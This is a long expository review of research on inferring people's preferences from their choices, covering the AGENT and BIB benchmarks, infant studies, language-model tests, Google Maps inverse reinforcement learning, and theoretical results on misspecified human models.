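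A system gets a pair of videos right if it gives the surprising ending the higher surprise score. Suppose the paths to the two objects are 10 units apart and a planner is 90% sure that the shape will go to the red object. Its surprise score is then 1 for red and 9 for blue. If it were only 51% sure, the scores would be 4.9 and 5.1, and it would still get the pair right. The accuracy figures therefore show whether a system favors the right ending, but not whether it is as confident as it should be.

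### What the network had learned

Shu and colleagues also asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the endings were. On average, the adults rated the surprising ending higher in every pair, and individual adults did so 91% of the time across all scenarios. The table gives results for the cost–reward trials only.

| Observer | Training | Equal routes | Harder obstacle before the less valued object |
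|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | None | 82% | 91% |
| Network | All kinds of trial | 82% | 97% |
| Planner | All kinds of trial | 90% | 100% |
| Network | Only the other version of the cost–reward trial | 48% | 48% |
| Planner | Only the other version of the cost–reward trial | 88% | 100% |
| Network | Only the other three scenarios | 55% | 95% |
| Planner | Only the other three scenarios | 83% | 100% |

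With training on every kind of trial, the network did as well as a single adult. When its training left out cost–reward trials, it scored 95% on the version where a harder obstacle blocks the less valued object and 55% on the version where the routes are equal. The 480 test pairs cover 13 kinds of trial, or about 37 pairs each, so the 55% could easily be guessing. Shu and colleagues found that the network relied on a cue from some of the simpler preference trials, in which the shape always moves away from the harder obstacle in the final video. This cue probably explains the 95%, since it gives the right answer in that version, but it doesn't help when the routes are equal.

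The planner's scores barely changed, but it had less to learn because Shu and colleagues supplied it with the idea that agents pursue objects, the rule that utility is reward minus cost, a path-planning method and a physics engine. Training only had to set the values. It still sometimes learned poor cost estimates. In trials where the shape jumped over a low wall, it could wrongly predict that the shape would walk around, and its accuracy there was between 75% and 85%.

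The planner also had the advantage of correct assumptions about the agents, because the researchers programmed the animated shapes to trade reward against effort. A high score on AGENT therefore shows that a planner can recover preferences from agents that fit its assumptions, though people often do not fit them. Both systems received exact descriptions of the scenes in these tests, so they did not have to recognise objects in a video.

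### Predicting the nearer object

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses flat shapes that move around a grid seen from above. BIB has no trial that sets cost against reward, but one of the failures on it involves cost. In the preference task, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. An observer who has learned which object the shape prefers should expect it to go to that object's new location.

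The researchers trained three neural networks on background episodes and measured surprise as the largest prediction error at any step of the final video. Two networks scored 48%, where guessing would give 50%, and the third scored 26% because it predicted that the shape would return to the old place. In about 70% of trials, the first two predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it had chosen before. But all three scored about 99% on a task in which the shape took either an efficient or an inefficient path to a single object.

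These networks had learned that agents save distance, but not that an agent will travel further for something it likes. This may be because none of BIB's 28,000 background episodes shows a shape passing a near object to reach a distant one. The episodes are of four kinds. Three contain only one goal object. The fourth contains two, but both are right beside the shape, so choosing the one it likes adds almost no distance. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that part of the failure has a different cause, the greater length of the test videos compared with those in the preference training. Under either explanation, more episodes of the same kinds might not have helped.

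They didn't test IRL, because standard IRL methods need to try out policies in the environment, and BIB provides only recordings. Many of those methods also model one agent at a time, whereas BIB introduces a new agent in each episode. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) addresses the second problem with a Bayesian model that covers several agents over several trials. But BIB's shapes choose their favourite object every time in the first eight videos, so an observer could score perfectly on the preference task by counting how often each object was chosen and ignoring distance.

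### How infants did on the same videos

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the larger of two experiments, 58 infants completed at least one of six tasks. Infants looked longer when the shape went to a new object after the swap (p = 0.049) and when a previously efficient shape took a needless detour (p = 0.008). A smaller experiment had also found both effects.

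The infants showed no reliable difference on the other four tasks, which included linking a preference to a particular agent and recognising that a blocked object is out of reach. Stojnić and colleagues also write that infants expect a previously inefficient shape to become efficient in a new setting. The evidence for this is thin, since looking times in that task didn't differ reliably (p = 0.12). The researchers' only support is that they found no reliable difference between this result and the one for efficient shapes.

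None of the three networks matched the infants well. Across the six tasks, their error in predicting the infants' relative looking times was between 0.30 and 0.49. An imaginary observer with no expectations, and so a surprise score of zero everywhere, had an error of 0.14. That low error means that the infants' average preferences for the surprising endings were modest.

### Language models watching a detour

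Language models already have a lot of general knowledge about people when they are given these tasks. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) tested five models on 47 pictures of an astronaut's path across different terrains to a care package. The models had to judge how costly each terrain was for the astronaut and how rewarding each package was. The task is close to the joint inference of the naive utility calculus. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 90 people.

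All the models' judgements were only weakly related to people's. The regression coefficients ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for cost and from −0.02 to 0.39 for reward, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest. Most of the models also struggled to count the packages, so they may have misread the pictures before reasoning about the astronaut. These models are from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are little evidence of how current models would do.

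A later test avoided the problem of vision by using text. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a person walking through rooms towards three restaurants. She can see at the start that the Chinese restaurant is open, but she walks on until she can see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The Japanese restaurant is closed in one version and open in the other.

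Suppose the observer thinks the diner is equally likely to prefer Japanese or Chinese food, and that she follows her taste 90% of the time at each decision. When she walks past the Chinese restaurant, the probability that she prefers Japanese food rises to 90%. If she then finds the Japanese restaurant closed and returns to the Chinese one, the probability stays at 90%, because anyone would turn back. If the Japanese restaurant is open and she still turns back, the probability falls to 50%. She takes the same walk and eats the same Chinese meal in both cases.

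The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, twenty hypotheses about her tastes and asked for the probability of each. They compared its direct answers with several ways of prompting it to reason, and with their own method. In their method, the model estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule is then applied with ordinary arithmetic. For the case where the Japanese restaurant was closed, the table shows the probability given to the best hypothesis, that she prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. For the case where it was open, the table shows the probability given to the three most suitable hypotheses, one of which is that she chooses at random.

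| Method | Closed: best hypothesis | Open: three suitable hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| All hypotheses equally likely | 5% | 15% |
| Direct answer | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| One chain of reasoning | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and acting) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion (reviews its earlier answers) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Language model with inverse planning | 48.4% | 41.8% |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave the best hypothesis less probability than it had before the walk. With ReAct and Reflexion, it became more confident that she preferred Chinese food because that is what she ate, which is the same mistake the visit counter makes. GPT-4o did much better when it only had to predict actions and a formula worked backwards from them to her preferences. Every method had the same facts about the rooms and restaurants, so the gap was in the inference. GPT-4o seems to have had much of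 the relevant knowledge but failed to work backwards from actions to preferences. The experiment didn't vary the length of the detour, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would treat a longer walk as evidence of a stronger preference.

More recent models still make mistakes when they infer preferences from demonstrations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of preferences for particular options and 52% of preferences about the order of actions. After seeing someone wash fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the washing. An observer who considered effort would have had an extra reason to notice the washing, because someone who didn't care about clean fruit could have skipped it.

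Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See*, tested models on more than 300 experiments and found that they were good at recognising intentions but worse at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position. Larger models were no better at the second task. This weakness could matter for inferring preferences, since an observer needs to know which options the person could see.

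### A test that separates cost from frequency

None of these recent studies varies the cost of a choice while keeping the number of choices fixed, and published tests of this kind on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compares vision-language models with people on a version of a classic infant task, in which an agent repeatedly approaches the same object. The task separates a preference for an object from a habit of going to one place, but an observer can solve it just by counting how often the agent approaches each object.

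In a simple test based on the restaurant diary, a model could read that a woman ate next door 48 times and across town 12 times, then rate how much she likes each restaurant. A second version would change only the length of the trip across town. The rating for the distant restaurant should rise as the trip gets longer, whereas a model that only counted visits would give the same rating. A third version would keep the long trip but reduce the visits from 12 to one. The rating should then fall, but a model that had merely learned to call the more distant place the favourite would not lower it. Because the test uses text, errors of vision would not affect the result.

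### Thirty-two million examples

In his 2019 review, Jara-Ettinger wrote that the best neural network for IRL at the time needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day, or about four every second for twelve waking hours. This is a good argument against the idea that infants start with nothing and learn about goals from labelled examples.

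The number of training examples is less useful as a measure of how far machines are from infants, because it depends on what the designers supply. The AGENT network matched a single adult on cost–reward trials after training on fewer than 2,000 trials, but it received a list of objects and obstacles instead of raw video, and it fell to chance when the researchers removed one kind of trial. GPT-4o had no training episodes for the restaurant task, but it had already learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Infants have months of experience with people and with their own bodies, and nobody knows how many examples that amounts to.

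Jara-Ettinger expected the need for data to shrink as researchers designed networks specifically for IRL. He also suggested combining a network that quickly generates a guess about what someone may want with a slower planning model that refines it. Gelpí and colleagues' method divides the work in a similar way, and the improvement came from the step outside the network.

Infants saw only eight introductory videos before each BIB test, while the networks trained on thousands of background episodes. Gandhi and colleagues point out that nobody has tried giving infants the background training. That training might help them with some of the four tasks on which they showed no clear expectation.

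## Learning from demonstrations with a wrong model of the person

Unlike the shapes in the infants' videos, human drivers don't choose exactly as a programmer intended, but a company that recommends routes still has to learn from them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a system that does this with IRL. The system had an advantage over most observers because the map already recorded much of what each route requires of a driver, such as the distance and likely travel time.

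### Learning from 110 million trips

The system treats each stretch of road as a state and each turn as an action, which makes about 200 million states worldwide. It also uses each stretch's surface, speed limit and road type. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips by people navigating with the app and tested it on another 10 million.

Every route for a given trip ends at the same place, so the value of the destination cancels out when routes are compared. A driver's choice of route shows only what the driver dislikes along the way, and the system gives every stretch of road a reward of zero or less. It can learn that people avoid unpaved roads, but not how much they wanted to reach the destination.

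An earlier method added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns to the predicted travel time. Worldwide, it recommended the exact route the driver took on 42.8% of car trips, and the IRL system did so on 49.6%. Barnes and colleagues report this as a 15.9% improvement, and they report a 24.1% improvement for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities. The average overlap between recommended and actual car routes rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the new exact matches were probably on trips where the earlier method's route was already close to the driver's.

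In the nine cities, methods that assume drivers always take the best route matched at most 48.5% of car trips, while the best methods that allow for noisy choices matched between 49.9% and 50.3%. The most accurate method assumed that drivers weigh many routes for the next few turns and expect to take the best one after that. It beat the runner-up by only 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.051), which is weak evidence that people plan this way.

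The most flexible version has a separate number for every possible move from one stretch of road to the next, 360 million in all, and some of these numbers make up for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, so the planner applied a heavy penalty for using it. Drivers used it anyway, and the program gave that stretch a large positive reward to offset the penalty. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a stretch with flexible posts as open to cars, and the program gave it a large negative reward.

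Both corrections improve the recommendations, but neither reflects a preference. Nottingham's drivers don't especially like the gate. The program had the wrong cost and stored the error in the reward, so if somebody later fixed the map but left the correction in place, the road would look better than it is. The drivers were also using the app's navigation, so some were probably following its suggestion, and accepting a default is weaker evidence of what someone wants than choosing a route independently.

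### Options the person never had

Barnes and colleagues considered a simpler design that would choose among the five or so routes Google Maps already suggests, but rejected it because the driver's route was often not among them. A program can detect that its model omits an option when somebody chooses that option. It gets no such warning when the model includes options that people never had.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

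They tested errors like this in four grid worlds with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. A simulated person picked the best route on her list of options. A robot inferred her rewards using its own list of her options, then planned a route for itself. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average, compared with one that knew her real options.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Where the best option appears | Average loss |
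|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Both lists | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Both lists | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

Each row averages 24 random cases, and the median loss was zero in every row. A few large losses, including one of 24.7, account for much of the average in the last row.

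The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either list, and if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. A single robot with a wrong list can still make either error.

Errors can be much worse when the best option appears only on the robot's list. Suppose a commuter can take a 40-minute bus or a 50-minute one, and takes the 40-minute bus. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that she dislikes travelling by 1 unit for every ten minutes or enjoys it by the same amount, and sets the consistency parameter β to 1. If the observer knows her options, her choice makes it 73% likely that she dislikes travelling.

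Now suppose the observer doesn't know about the slower bus and believes she could have taken a 20-minute train or a 10-minute tram, though neither was running. Her bus is then the slowest option the observer considers, and the observer becomes 96% sure that she enjoys long journeys. Adding the 50-minute bus to the options lowers this only to 88%.

An ordinary human habit can have a similar effect. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end of a journey. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. It assumed that the person had rejected this route and lost 0.67 as a result.

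Freedman and colleagues suggest giving a robot a long list of options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in both the peanuts example and the goal example, the robot's list was too long. Their suggestion to have the robot check with the person when a choice looks unrealistic seems safer.

### Options that are almost the same

Even an accurate list of options can mislead an observer who counts similar options separately. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the routes are equally good, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two more routes on the right that barely differ from the first lowers the probability of going left to 25%, although the left-hand route is unchanged.

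Their correction divides each option's weight by the number of options like it:

P(a) ∝ exp(U(a)) / Σ s(a, b)

Here s(a, b) is the similarity of options a and b. We can scale it to equal 1 when the options have the same features, and it approaches 0 as they become more different. The sum covers every option b, including a itself. If the three right-hand routes count as identical, each one's weight is divided by 3, and the probability of going left returns to 50%.

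An experiment tested this on 77 people recruited online. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw three good routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, Boltzmann choice predicted 23% and the corrected model predicted 47.5%. The result counts against Boltzmann choice, but the sample is too small to show how much similarity matters. Taken at face value, it means that the three similar routes together attracted people about as much as 1.3 separate routes would.

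The correction changes how much an observer learns from a demonstration. Under Boltzmann choice, a route with many near-duplicates counts as weak evidence of the person's preferences, because the similar routes split the probability, while an unusual route counts as strong evidence. In simulations, each model inferred preferences better when the simulated person chose according to that model.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. A program can't list every possible arm movement, so theirs drew random samples of alternatives. In the laptop task, with one demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, the corrected inferences varied less from sample to sample than the Boltzmann ones, but with all 12 demonstrations pooled, they varied more. Nobody knew the people's true rewards, so we can't tell from this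 experiment which inferences were more accurate.

### What happens to the scarce toy

The correction would also remove much of the usual explanation of the toy-box results. In the box with 20 red toys and 80 blue ones, red has a penalty of 1.386 under Boltzmann choice. If toys of one colour count as identical, the correction divides each red toy's weight by 20 and each blue toy's weight by 80. This removes the penalty, so five red choices give the same evidence of a preference for red whatever the mix in the box.

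Partial similarity hardly changes this. If two toys of the same colour have a similarity of only 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.27. At 0.65, roughly what the left-or-right study implies for routes, it falls to 0.02. Yet children were much more likely to infer a preference when the chosen toy was scarce.

An observer could still respond to scarcity for other reasons. The correction doesn't remove the effort of searching for a red toy, because that effort is part of the toy's utility. The observer might also suspect that the puppet was grabbing toys blindly, in which case the observer would learn nothing about its taste. Suppose the observer thinks blind grabbing and deliberate choice are equally likely, and that a puppet choosing deliberately prefers one colour by 2 units, with either colour equally likely to be the preferred one. After five reds, the observer is 99.9% sure that the puppet prefers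 red if the box held 20 red toys, and 72% sure if it held 80.

This version keeps the correction and still reproduces the children's pattern. It also fits the finding that infants drew different conclusions when balls fell out of a box than when a person picked them. A robot with the corrected model would need a similar addition to notice what a preschooler does.

### How far a small error can spread

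Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function has a single unknown parameter, which is near 0 if she prefers low numbers and near 1 if she prefers high ones. Suppose she prefers low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny range around one high number. The range can be so narrow that her choice probabilities are almost the same as the model's. But if the one recorded choice falls inside it, the observer infers the opposite of what she wants.

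Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded. That is reasonable if quirks are scattered at random, but some quirks make people more likely to choose the actions they affect. A donor who likes round numbers, for example, will have many round donations on record.

The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes attractive again as the parameter rises further. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues give a small maze that violates it, where going up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between. When the condition holds,

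average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. Because the error is squared, reducing the divergence to a hundredth reduces the upper bound on the error only to a tenth.

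The guarantee is also weaker for rare choices. With two options and β at 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. This bound is 0.16 for a restaurant someone visits on 20% of evenings, but 0.0099 for one she visits on 1%. If friends drag her to the distant restaurant on one extra evening in a hundred, the inferred difference in utility changes by 0.06 when her visits rise from 20% to 21% of evenings, but by 0.70 when they rise from 1% to 2%.

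Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in which simulated people overestimated their control over events or cared too little about later rewards. In another experiment, ten real people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers built a model of how these people played, and as they gradually moved the observer's assumptions towards it, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the observer inferred only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that the reward can be identified from the data. The observer had little chance to mistake a cost for a dislike, as it can in the restaurant example.

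### When no error is small enough

Skalse and Abate measure error with a metric that is zero when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They object to using the numerical distance between the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which policy is better, and two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close even though they rank policies in reverse order.

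By this measure, they show that the Boltzmann model tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann chooser with a slightly different reward function would. The model might tolerate a mild habit of ordering coffee, since the habit looks like a slightly greater liking for coffee, but it doesn't tolerate even a small error in the discount factor.

Suppose a man can borrow money worth 90 units to him now, and repaying it a year later will cost him 100. With a discount factor of 0.90, the gain and the cost cancel. If his real discount factor is 0.92, the loan has a utility of −2, and he accepts 12% of such offers when β is 1. An observer who assumes 0.90 can explain his reluctance only by supposing that he dislikes borrowing itself, by 2 units. The observer would then expect him to be just as reluctant to borrow 90 units and repay 90 the same afternoon.

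With a loan a tenth of the size, the same mistake would produce an imaginary dislike of only 0.2. The damage depends on the size of the nearly cancelling rewards, which Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't limit. Their test is strict, because one pair of reward functions that the observer could badly confuse is enough to fail it. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the reward has a known form and the extra condition holds, so the two papers don't contradict each other. A designer who can rule out enormous rewards that almost cancel is in a better position than the theorem suggests, provided the true reward function isn't among those ruled out.

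Watching the man consider both loans would reveal the error, because a fixed dislike of borrowing would lower the utility of each loan by the same amount, whereas the wrong discount factor produces a dislike that grows with the size of the loan.

### The same behaviour with opposite wishes

Without further assumptions, a program can't learn both a person's reward function and how that person errs. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain a 2018 proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The proof concerns planners, the procedures that turn rewards into actions. If the observer may choose any planner, then any reward function can fit the behaviour, because one possible planner ignores rewards and always produces the recorded behaviour.

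Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify what a person wants. After the woman from the diary moved house, the observer found that the distant restaurant was worth 1.614 more to her and that travelling lowered her reward by 1 per unit of distance, with β at 1. Suppose instead that β is −1, so she tends to choose whatever she wants least. Then the restaurant next door is worth 1.614 more to her and she enjoys travelling, and the formula gives the same probabilities for every dinner at every address. This second explanation is absurd, but writing it down takes only a few more minus signs. Skalse and Abate note that Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers an observer who looks for the simplest combination of reward function and planner.

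The proof rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but an observer who makes assumptions can still learn them. Most people would reject the second story because they assume that others are more or less trying to get what they want. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption with a program that started from a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrations. A second program learned the planner from tasks with known rewards. Both programs relied on the assumption that the person plans the same way in similar tasks.

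Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators in small mazes. Six chose the best action according to their own way of planning. One of these planned soundly, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident or otherwise biased. The remaining six demonstrators were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, and how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

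| Method | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Actions predicted, perfect demonstrator | Reward earned, average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% | 71.9% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a perfect starting point | 88.5% | 63.6% | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% | 2.6% |

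The last method predicted actions best but was almost useless for inferring what the demonstrator wanted. The prediction scores are hard to interpret on their own because several actions are often equally good in these mazes. Even so, a method can clearly score well without finding the right reward function.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a learned planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this only for demonstrators who don't err at random. The exact planner earned 8.7% with two of the six noisy demonstrators, and across all 12 demonstrators it averaged well below both learned planners that had some help. Versions of the learned planner trained to expect perfect or Boltzmann choice also did worse, averaging 67.0% and 79.7%.

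Tasks with known rewards exist outside simulations. For example, a man who pulls at a door marked "push" obviously wants to get in, so we learn something from his mistake about how he acts, but nothing new about his goal. But the second program had a generous supply of such tasks, with 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards for every 1,000 without. People may also make different kinds of mistakes when opening doors than when making career decisions.

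### Better records and more doubt

Several of these errors come from what was recorded, before any inference. Google's program had the length of every road but no record that the gate stayed open. A useful record would include which trains were running and whether the commuter knew about them, and, for the drivers, the route the app had suggested. When a program has the wrong options or costs, a better algorithm may only make it assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

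Changes in circumstances can then show whether the model is wrong. We would learn more about the commuter from her first journey after the tram reopens than from another month of 40-minute bus rides, just as the second loan revealed that the discount factor was wrong.

Some errors will remain, so the program should allow for the possibility that its list of options is wrong. Suppose an observer starts out 99% sure that the commuter dislikes travelling, as most people do, and sees her take the 40-minute bus three times. The probability that she dislikes travelling falls to 0.7% if the observer is certain that the train and tram were running, but only to 77% if the observer allows a 5% chance that neither was running and that her only alternative was the 50-minute bus.

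An assistant that is 99.3% sure she enjoys long journeys will see no reason to ask and may book her a scenic detour, while one that is 77% sure she dislikes them has good reason to check.

Asking her can help correct what an observer inferred from her choices, because a cancelled train doesn't affect her answer. Comparisons and corrections can help in the same way, and Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. But more evidence does little to help an observer who trusts the demonstrations too much. Suppose she says she hates long journeys, and such statements are right four times out of five. The overconfident observer would raise the probability that she hates them only from 0.7% to 2.8%, while the observer who had doubts about the trains would raise it from 77% to 93%.

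### Whether to build in human assumptions

The commuter example partly supports giving programs the assumptions that people make. A human observer would start by believing that few people enjoy a slow bus, and would soon wonder about the trains. Programs have to make some assumption, and the most basic human one is that people mostly try to get what they want. In the mazes, that assumption accounted for the difference between 2.6% and 86.4%.

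Such knowledge matters most when data are scarce. Google had 110 million trips to learn from, while a household robot might observe sixty dinners. Language models may supply some of this knowledge, as GPT-4o did in the 2025 restaurant study by Gelpí and colleagues.

A detailed but wrong assumption about human weakness can do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that attributes everything to temptation might infer that he enjoys writing through the night and delete his draft so that he can do it again. A program that treated his lateness as noise would learn less from it but might also do less damage.

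People's assumptions about each other can also be mistaken. They seem to underestimate habit, as the commuting experiments suggested, and they may misjudge how similar options affect choices. In the candy experiments, adults treated identical copies of a rejected bag as extra evidence of a preference, as if each copy were another chance to choose differently. But when Bobu and colleagues gave people extra routes that were nearly the same, the additions affected their choices much less than that reasoning implies. Candy and routes are different enough that the comparison isn't conclusive. If it holds up, a program that inferred preferences the way human observers do would make the same mistake.

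It is safer to include human assumptions as hypotheses that can be rejected if the data contradict them, and to test them on people whose preferences are already known. For scarcity, the test would be whether people who keep taking a scarce toy like it more than people who keep taking a common toy like theirs. The toy-box studies couldn't check this because the choosers were puppets and actors.
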